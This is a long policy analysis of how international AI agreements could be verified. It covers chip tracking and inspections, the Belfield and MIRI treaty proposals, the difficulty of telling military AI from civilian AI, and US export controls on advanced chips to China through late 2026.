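| Fab | Material accountancy and checks of the building against its plans | Meters on machines, gate monitoring and checks of the building | Whether the fab makes more chips than it reports |
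| Transit | Comparing what one plant ships with what the next receives | A named holder at each step, cameras and GPS | Who last had a missing chip |
| Storage sites and datacentres | Counting numbered fuel assemblies | Random checks of serial numbers | Whether declared chips are still there |
| Chips in use | Seals and environmental sampling | Tamper checks and random copies of model weights | Which training runs a chip took part in |
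| Disposal | Watching the destruction of missiles | Watching the destruction of chips | Whether old chips are really out of use |
| Undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence and short-notice visits | The same, plus monitoring of purchases of datacentre equipment | Whether a state has a secret fab or datacentre |

### Two proposed agreements

States would need a reason to accept these checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making them a condition of buying advanced chips. An International AI Agency would set standards and carry out inspections, as the IAEA does. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant.

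The agreement would develop in four phases. In the first, the chip-producing countries would number every advanced chip and register its owner. They could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second phase, they would make each holder responsible for the chips in its possession and audit the register at random. In the third, new chips would have security features, such as a component that slows the chip or shuts it down unless it receives regular authorisation. The producers would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. The earlier phases would also help enforce existing US export controls, so governments could begin them without committing to the last.

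Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China. He acknowledges that outsiders might resent the arrangement, as some resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons and states that are not. Exclusion would also give outsiders a reason to smuggle chips or learn to make their own.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement, jointly led by China and the United States. They believe that AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task could lead to human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP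 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

Member states would track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these sites, at least until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could take over some of the work. Enforcing so low a limit by random sampling alone would be laborious. For 10^24 FLOP and today's stock of chips, the formula Shavit uses implies more than 4,600 inspectors.

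The 16-chip allowance fits the higher limit much better than the lower one. At 10^15 FLOP a second each, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips for a run that the law required to be monitored.

Belfield and the MIRI group also disagree about old chips. Belfield thinks they matter little, because they soon become obsolete and a country cut off from new ones falls behind. Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that existing chips could still train a dangerous model, however small a share of the total they become. Each is right for a different goal. Denying a rival new chips may be enough to keep it away from the frontier, but a ban on reaching a particular level of capability has to cover every chip that could be used to reach it.

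The MIRI draft acknowledges that governments are not ready for the full version, so it would also come into force in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Nuclear verification developed in stages too. According to Baker, international safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

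### How much overlapping checks add

If these schemes have enough checks, no single one has to be very reliable. Baker counts at least five layers of checks against a serious attempt to hold and use many chips at undeclared sites: two on getting the chips there, two on storing and using them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. He counts three layers against tampering with chips at declared sites.

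Suppose each of the five layers has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, all five will miss it one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. A single layer with a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, which he thinks some of the layers could achieve, would miss it 10 per cent of the time.

But the layers may not fail independently. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone in the inspectorate is warning the state about every check, so that all five layers fail together, the chance of a miss rises from 3 to about 13 per cent. Five mediocre layers would then be worse than one good one. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest state in a given year, at least one of the five will do so in about 23 per cent of years.

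Intelligence agencies have been the main source of leads on secret nuclear plants. Baker identified four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Nearly all these cases occurred in states where the Additional Protocol was not in force, so inspectors may now be able to find more for themselves than these cases suggest. Even so, a chip agreement would probably also depend heavily on national intelligence.

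### What the schemes depend on

All these proposals assume that the most capable models will continue to need large numbers of specialised chips. Belfield says his own proposal would be much less compelling if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they needed.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms are already reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an allowance of 16 H100s would have to shrink to five after one year, and to less than one chip after three, to keep the same capability out of reach. They therefore also want to ban some AI research, and to enforce the ban partly through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but will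 become less so the longer governments wait.

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security hardware, and that governments might be unable to find them all. AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific software, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to detect a training run. Until someone finds one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the system, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

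Chip owners must also be willing to let inspectors in. Baker thinks they will refuse unless engineers develop a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. He considers this one of the two main preparations for any AI treaty. The other is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments could quickly expand.

Even if all these conditions hold, Sastry and colleagues expect the controls to weaken over time, as better chips and algorithms bring dangerous capabilities within reach of people with little computing power. They think safeguards would mainly delay this, and that governments should use the time to build defences.

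## The case that military and civilian AI cannot be told apart

Inspectors using Shavit's random checks could establish that several thousand chips had spent a month on one training run, but not whether the model was meant for a hospital or an air force. Nuclear safeguards exist to keep peaceful material out of weapons, and some critics think no AI inspectorate could do the equivalent, because it could not recognise a military use.

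The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make the fullest version of this objection in *Dual Use Deception*. They ask why states managed to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses, such as warships and nuclear plants, but failed to limit others, such as anti-satellite weapons.

### Distinguishability and integration

An arms control agreement works only if each side can find out whether the other is cheating. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how serious this tradeoff is.

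Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship's heavy guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like one that surveys crops. Inspectors have to look more closely at technologies with lower distinguishability.

Integration is how deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on a technology. Nuclear technology has few uses, and its plants are separate from other industry, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Inspectors in a drone factory might learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

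| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would expose secrets, but states need few of them: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Low distinguishability | States need intrusive inspections and can often tolerate them: nuclear and chemical technology | States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

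Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

To test the theory, they scored 24 weapons technologies from the industrial revolution onwards. The score for distinguishability depends on how the military version looks, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. The score for integration depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheap each unit is. There are 29 cases because some technologies changed over time and appear more than once.

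Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing verification system. States had more success limiting technologies that were widely used but easy to recognise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could usually recognise a warship while it was still in the shipyard.

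Long-range rockets are a useful case because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. American analysts could distinguish them from a distance, and the two governments agreed to missile limits without on-site inspections.

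A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Those talks failed, as did two more rounds in the 1980s.

Politics changed as well as technology. By the 1970s the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces, and at the end of that decade their relations worsened sharply. Vaynman and Volpe give good reasons to think technology had an effect of its own, but there are too few cases to show how large it was.

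The scores also involve judgement, since the codebook sets no fixed weights for the different attributes. The main data also exclude components and means of production, because they are neither weapons nor platforms for delivering them. In an illustrative table, Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone, along with electricity and the internal combustion engine. But none of these is in the main data, so the data do not test whether states could agree to limit chips.

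### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They put AI squarely in the dead zone. To verify limits on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it. That access might reveal a great deal about a country's army and its other industries, whereas a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about either. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for such models.

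They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary cargo ship. A drone network built to monitor crops could switch to battlefield reconnaissance once its software had learned the new task, perhaps within hours.

Governments could counteract this by deliberately making military systems different. When they put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, they also made the missiles easier to identify. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to make military AI identifiable on purpose. Members would put a cryptographic watermark in every military AI system, and might run such systems on special chips or isolated networks. They would audit one another, and supply military AI only to countries that followed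 the same rules. The cartel would keep missiles, ships and aircraft recognisable so that states could still negotiate limits on them, but it would not limit AI itself.

Companies might join because governments are large customers and could exclude firms that stayed out. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from the markets it regulated could have cost them $600 million a year.

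A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want to identify them. A state that wanted to cheat would leave it off a military system, which would then look civilian. To catch this, auditors would have to search unmarked systems and closed military networks, the kind of access the theory predicts states will refuse. Vaynman and Volpe partly concede the point. They think the cartel could hold only if a secret lead were short-lived and brought little advantage, and if compliance did not reveal sensitive company information.

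They also doubt that any single country could impose rules on the rest, partly because they think AI development has no choke points like those created by rare materials or specialised factories. But ASML's monopoly on EUV machines appears to be such a choke point.

### What inspectors could learn from chips

Much of the argument depends on the difference between AI-specific and military-specific items. Inspectors can tell a B300 from a phone chip by its memory and matrix circuits, so it is AI-specific, but it is not military-specific because a defence ministry buys the same B300 as a bank.

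Hickey wrote *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) while at OpenAI. In it, he rates how easily military and civilian AI can be told apart at each stage of development. He finds that computing power, data and algorithms reveal little about a system's purpose, though computing power is the most promising of the three.

Inspectors in a datacentre could read serial numbers and confirm who owned the chips, but they would still need to know who was using them and for what. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a description of the work might not show whether a cluster is civilian or military, because the same chips can simulate the climate one day and a military campaign the next.

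Inspectors have faced this problem with other general-purpose equipment. After the First World War, the Allies tried to remove arms machinery from Germany, where many of about 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Their inspectors had orders to separate general-use machines from those built specially for war material, but many machines could serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe write that one firm, Rhein-Metall, disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning, and Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war.

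Some military chips differ from commercial ones because durability and reliability in the field often matter more than speed. A radiation-hardened chip keeps working after a dose that would corrupt or destroy an ordinary one. Nuclear missiles and military satellites need such chips, but so do weather satellites and space probes. Inspectors could irradiate a sample to see how much it withstands. Resistance to the sudden burst from a nuclear explosion would be more suspicious than resistance to the slow dose a satellite receives in orbit, but the buyer's identity might be better evidence of military use than the test. Most of these chips are much too slow to train a large model, so they are a better sign of military use than of advanced AI.

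The best evidence that a processor has a military use is usually the weapon that contains it. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable because its shape, testing and deployment give clues to its purpose. But the processor itself may be ordinary. He expects armed forces to use mostly older kinds of chip even when they put foundation models into weapons, and a system that tracked only the newest chips would miss these.

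Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with an extra processor that lets outsiders verify how the chip has behaved. They accept that such a chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. If a treaty limited which decisions a missile's AI could make on its own, inspectors would have to examine the missile's software, which few armed forces would willingly show a rival.

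### What inspectors could learn from models and software

A file of general model weights is a long list of numbers that doesn't show what the model is for. Inspectors would have to run the model to find out what it could do, and even then they wouldn't learn how its owner intends to use it. Hickey gives the example of a model for medical diagnosis that could also help sort battlefield casualties. A customer-service model could likewise analyse intelligence. Telling military and civilian models apart gets harder as models become more general, because skills such as long-term planning are useful to both a logistics company and an army.

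Developers adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Inspectors could learn more from this data. If someone has tuned a model on satellite images to detect an adversary's missile movements, the images strongly indicate its purpose. But a state would probably keep such images secret, since they also show what its satellites can see. Fine-tuning also takes little computing power, so a state could show inspectors the general model and tune it after they had left.

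Targeting software is the easiest of the digital items to identify as military, provided inspectors can see the complete system. A program that finds lorries in aerial photographs could belong to a traffic department, but if it passes their coordinates to an artillery battery, its purpose is obvious. Inspectors would need access to a working military network to see that connection. Rules on which civilian customers may use general models after release would give inspectors no information about this network.

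| Item | AI-specific? | Military-specific? | What inspectors would need to judge its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre AI chip | Yes | No | The user's identity and the work on the chip |
| Radiation-hardened chip | Usually not | Partly | Radiation tests and the buyer's identity |
| Processor inside a weapon | Sometimes | Often only the weapon is | A view of the weapon, or its software if the rules concern what the AI decides |
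| General model weights | Yes | No | Evidence of how the owner uses the model |
| Model tuned for military tasks | Yes | Often | The tuning data, or tests on military tasks |
| Targeting software | Not always | Yes, as a complete system | The code and its links to sensors and weapons |

### The contrast with enriched uranium

Evidence of purpose tends to become stronger as access becomes harder, from the datacentre chip to the tuned model and the targeting system, but there are exceptions. A missile on its launcher is plainly military, yet a satellite can photograph it. Algorithms are difficult to inspect because companies guard the details, yet Hickey gives them the lowest rating of all. He also considers the inputs to AI the least militarily threatening stage, so uncertainty about their purpose may matter less than uncertainty about a finished weapon.

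Nuclear inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium, which helps to show whether it is for power stations or weapons. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with computations, which leave no physical trace. Shavit's copies of model weights are meant to create such a trace. They would show that a training run had taken place and how large it was, but not the model's intended use.

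The level of uranium enrichment doesn't reveal a state's intentions either. A state may want highly enriched uranium for submarines, or it may stockpile reactor fuel to get a head start on a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe class the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a weapon. They argue that states accept nuclear inspections largely because inspectors see little else of military value.

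Measuring enrichment can rule out use in a nuclear weapon, because uranium enriched to 4 per cent cannot explode in one, whatever its owner intends. A general model has no such limit, and one that answers customers' emails can also summarise intercepted messages without further training. The comparison therefore supports the critics' case, because nothing makes AI physically unfit for military use before it is built into a specialised military system.

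*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and claims that military and civilian AI are completely inseparable, and that restricting one while permitting the other is therefore structurally impossible. This is nearly true of chips and general models. But tuned models, targeting systems and weapons do differ from civilian products, and the difficulty with those is getting access to them.

### No equivalent of plutonium, and no clear threshold

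Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's AI Frontiers commentary, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), raises two further objections that would stand even if inspectors could recognise military AI.

Proponents of this view argue that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold, as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If freely available models are good enough for most military work, states will also have less reason to stockpile the chips that inspectors count.

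However, enriched uranium is scarce because few organisations can build and run an enrichment plant, not because of a natural shortage, and advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason. The objection is stronger as a warning about how long chip controls will remain useful. If algorithms are improving as fast as Scher and colleagues believe, control over chips will lose its value much faster than control over plutonium has.

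Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has no clear threshold. AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon changes how other states treat its owner. The IAEA can base its significant quantities on the material needed for one bomb, but no known amount of computing turns a civilian model into a decisive military one. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

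The lack of a threshold also makes it hard to decide how often to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can yet predict improvements in AI well enough to make a similar estimate.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, which would create a threshold after all, but they consider the idea unproven. Scher and colleagues start from that possibility. Much of the disagreement about nuclear-style controls therefore comes from different expectations about what AI will become.

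### Limits that ignore purpose

Advocates of chip safeguards reply that the same limit should apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to establish how much computing a run used, but not why anyone wanted the model. Police can similarly enforce a weight limit on a bridge without knowing what a lorry is carrying.

Inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, and large runs from small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this is difficult partly because many AI chips are general processors. It considers chips that can only do inference as one remedy. Some existing designs lack the operations for backpropagation, the step in training that works out how to adjust each weight. Engineers would still have to make sure that training a model on such chips was impractical.

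The limit would also have to apply to the armed forces. If governments could exempt military runs, they could label any forbidden run military, and inspectors would again have to judge its purpose. Without an exemption, inspectors would need some access to military datacentres. Daley warns that even a check on the size of a run could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its security services. A limit that ignores purpose therefore solves much of the distinguishability problem but not the integration problem.

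A limit on training compute would also fail to stop most military uses of AI. According to Hickey, the models that armed forces already use tend to need far less computing power than foundation models. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a company legally trains a general model with 8 × 10^24. An army could use another 1 per cent of that to fine-tune it for targeting, and the total would still be well below the limit. The limit therefore addresses the concerns of people who fear the most capable models, whoever owns them, but offers little to those who want to restrict AI in weapons.

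Civilian users would bear much of the burden of controls on computing power. Hickey calls such controls a coarse tool because they often reduce civilian and military capacity together. A company that needed a very large model to search for new drugs would face the same refusal as a weapons laboratory. Under the MIRI draft, no company could train a new model even on the scale of GPT-4.

The drawbacks would be greater if governments did not trust the monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks. States could let one another see all the work done on their chips, but their companies and customers would lose privacy. As a last resort, states could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would stop inference on those chips as well as training.

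Scher and colleagues would prefer to let factories keep making AI chips, because they expect large benefits from supervised use of the chips. If states could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, one alternative they suggest is to ban the production of new AI chips. Hospitals, banks and universities would then have to rely on existing chips, even if they had never planned a large training run.

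## The case for national export controls instead of shared safeguards

A government that refuses to sell AI chips to a rival doesn't need to tell military uses from civilian ones, because the refusal covers both. The United States has followed this policy towards China since 2022, with exceptions. It does so mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

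### Denial compared with safeguards

Under safeguards, a state can buy and use the technology if it lets outsiders check what it has. An exporting government can instead deny a state the technology by regulating the sellers, which requires no promise from that state.

| | Safeguards | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the checks | The state that holds the item | The seller, and the buyer as far as the seller can investigate it |
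| Consent | The state agrees by treaty | The buyer's government has no say |
| What they get in return | The technology, for permitted uses | Nothing, unless the exporting government grants a licence |
| What a violation triggers | A report to the inspectorate's board and possibly the UN Security Council | Penalties for the seller and blacklisting of the buyer |

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put seven South-East Asian companies on its Entity List of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to serve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one was Megaspeed, a Singapore datacentre company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. The Chinese government had never promised to keep such chips out, so the American government could punish the companies but could not accuse China of breaking an agreement.

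Export controls also don't restrict how the exporting country uses its own chips. The MIRI draft would limit training runs in American datacentres as well as Chinese ones, whereas export controls let American developers train whatever they like. The controls therefore offer something to people who fear a rival's AI, but very little to people who fear the most capable AI regardless of who builds it.

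### The argument for denial

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that the AI race is unusual because AI helps to improve AI. He says that the further ahead a country is, the faster its lead grows, and that the outcome will directly affect the military balance with China. If he is right, even a partly evaded export control that delays China by a year now could leave it several years behind later, though the delay would stay at roughly a year if AI speeds up research only a little.

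Supporters can also point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which makes it US policy to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren cited this passage when they objected to sales of Nvidia's H200, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. They added that the Justice Department had recently described such chips as integral to modern military applications. The wording concerns what an item could contribute, whatever the buyer intends. Vaynman and Volpe see the overlap between military and civilian AI as an obstacle to inspections, but supporters of export controls see it as a reason to refuse the sale.

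Supporters of national export controls also point to the scarcity of chips. MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan* reports that Mast wants American and allied companies to get the best chips first, without having to outbid Chinese companies that want to buy millions. High-bandwidth memory is in effect sold out, so a chip built for a Chinese customer probably does mean one fewer for someone else.

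Denial is also quick, because one government can impose it alone. The IAEA needed about four years to get from Programme 93+2 to the Model Additional Protocol, and any state could then decline to sign. BIS can change a licensing rule in a day. The choke points in chipmaking make denial more effective. Huawei already ships AI chips, so Mast goes too far in claiming that China cannot make its own chips without foreign machines and probably won't be able to for years. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, rates Nvidia's H200, which is no longer the company's best chip, as far more advanced than any Chinese competitor.

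### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

In 2022 the Biden administration ordered Nvidia to stop selling its most advanced chips to China without a licence. The company told investors that the government wanted to keep the chips from military users. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued general controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia later designed slower chips for the Chinese market, including the H20.

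Some in Congress thought BIS still granted too many licences. In a January 2024 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained of a free-trade mentality left over from the end of the Cold War, and said officials should regulate business rather than speak for it.

The Biden administration published a much wider measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have managed the spread of AI computing power worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

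On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue. FDD describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the other American chips then allowed for sale there. BIS put the policy into a rule the following month. It would now judge each application to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China on its merits, instead of presuming that it would refuse.

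Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the buyer had procedures for screening its own customers. They also had to list any remote users in China and seven other countries (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the laboratory had to compare the chips' actual capabilities with those stated in the application and could have no financial ties to anyone in the deal.

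These conditions partly resemble safeguards, because a Chinese company accepts some scrutiny in exchange for chips. But the laboratory test takes place before the chips leave the United States, so it can show how fast they are but not where they are a year later.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

Licence records are normally confidential, but Mast used a provision of the 2018 act to publish them on 19 November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 per cent.

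Mathur lists the larger approvals in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could buy about as many, the ride-hailing company Didi almost 100,000, and Alibaba 75,000. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the approved chips amounted to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents or more, nearly as many as Anthropic was using in December 2025.

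Chris McGuire, a former White House official, found it astonishing that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. He was counting Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. However, FDD dates Alibaba's listing to June 2026, after BIS had granted these licences. Without Alibaba, the share is about 22 per cent, which is still a lot for a policy meant to keep chips away from China's armed forces.

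The records list these orders as "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Beijing was also restricting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China had its own import licences for the H200, and that most of the chips ByteDance and Tencent could buy had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

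### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and published it four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using datacentres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

BIS pointedly mentions in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government had disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Other provisions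 concern foreign fabs and AI models.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act

BIS can relax its rules as easily as it tightens them, so members of both parties want to put some of the controls into law. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, days after the H200 announcement. His draft would have required the government to notify Congress before adversaries could buy any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). He modelled this on the rules for arms exports, under which Congress receives notice of large sales and can pass a joint resolution to block one. The president can veto the resolution, so blocking a sale he supports usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

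The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite what Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) calls a prominent opponent in the White House. The version under discussion in late 2026 goes further by banning some sales outright. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that it would bar China and other countries of concern from buying chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Both say the bill would also restrict remote access. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so a ban at the Blackwell level would not by itself end H200 licensing.

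The Match Act requires the Commerce and State departments to identify the chipmaking equipment that the United States and its allies should control, and the Chinese plants that do advanced manufacturing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). American officials would first negotiate with allies to align their rules. If that failed, the administration would have to apply US controls to foreign companies. Washington generally justifies such controls by the American technology in the companies' products.

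Earlier drafts would also have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports that the latest draft would let them do so with American permission. Scrutinising a licence for each repair might slow a Chinese fab, but a ban could eventually have stopped its machines.

Supporters have tried to attach both bills to the annual defence authorisation act, together with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. The House passed its own defence bill in July 2026, and the Senate's version already contained all three measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the necessary leaders to agree to include the measures in the final text. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released that text and neither house had voted on it.

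Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump could hardly veto one, since he wants its military spending. But the White House can still lobby for changes before the text is final. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, removed from that year's act.

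### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, though it tells investors not to count on any revenue from China. ASML has more to lose, since it expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Much of the cost of the Match Act would therefore fall on Dutch and Japanese companies, and their governments would have to accept American controls or have Washington impose them.

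Critics also expect export controls to speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, whereas continued sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes both this view and the counterargument that sales fill gaps in China's supply, and that Beijing already pursues self-reliance and squeezes out foreign firms as its own improve. These positions are partly compatible, since sales could give China more computing power this year and still slow its chip industry over ten years.

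Beijing limited imports of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, which supports the reply. It might have been less cautious if the United States had not cut off supplies in 2022, but we can't check this. Chinese companies still want American chips. They or their suppliers applied for 3.4 million in six months, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a $150 million contract to rent B300s until it cancelled because of the November rule, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

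The Chinese government calls the three bills an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. It also distrusts the hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. This distrust is not a problem for supporters of denying China chips, because a buyer who refuses a tracked chip goes without one. Shared safeguards would fail if the buyer refused, because they need the buyer to accept both the chip and the check.

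Critics also say that Washington runs its controls badly. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials describe tens of thousands of stalled licence applications and a National Security Council stripped of technical experts. One former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Others worry that the government trades security decisions for revenue or concessions, as its 25 per cent share of H200 sales suggests. Mast's committee has approved bills to hire more specialists, post more BIS officers abroad and reward whistleblowers. The bills might fix the staff shortage, but they would not stop a president from bargaining with the controls.

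### Using the same tools in a mutual agreement

Nuclear exporters already combine refusal with safeguards by selling the equipment on their trigger lists only to states that accept inspectors. Belfield proposes eventually attaching a similar condition to chip sales.

Some parts of the current export controls would also be useful for shared safeguards. Licence files record the seller, buyer, chip type and quantity for each sale, which is a start on an international register. The list of remote users begins to show who does the computing. Any agreement that limits chip speed would need laboratories like those in the H200 rule. But China is unlikely to accept the current ones, which must have their headquarters in the United States and no Chinese owner. Each side would need its own laboratory, or both would have to trust a third one.

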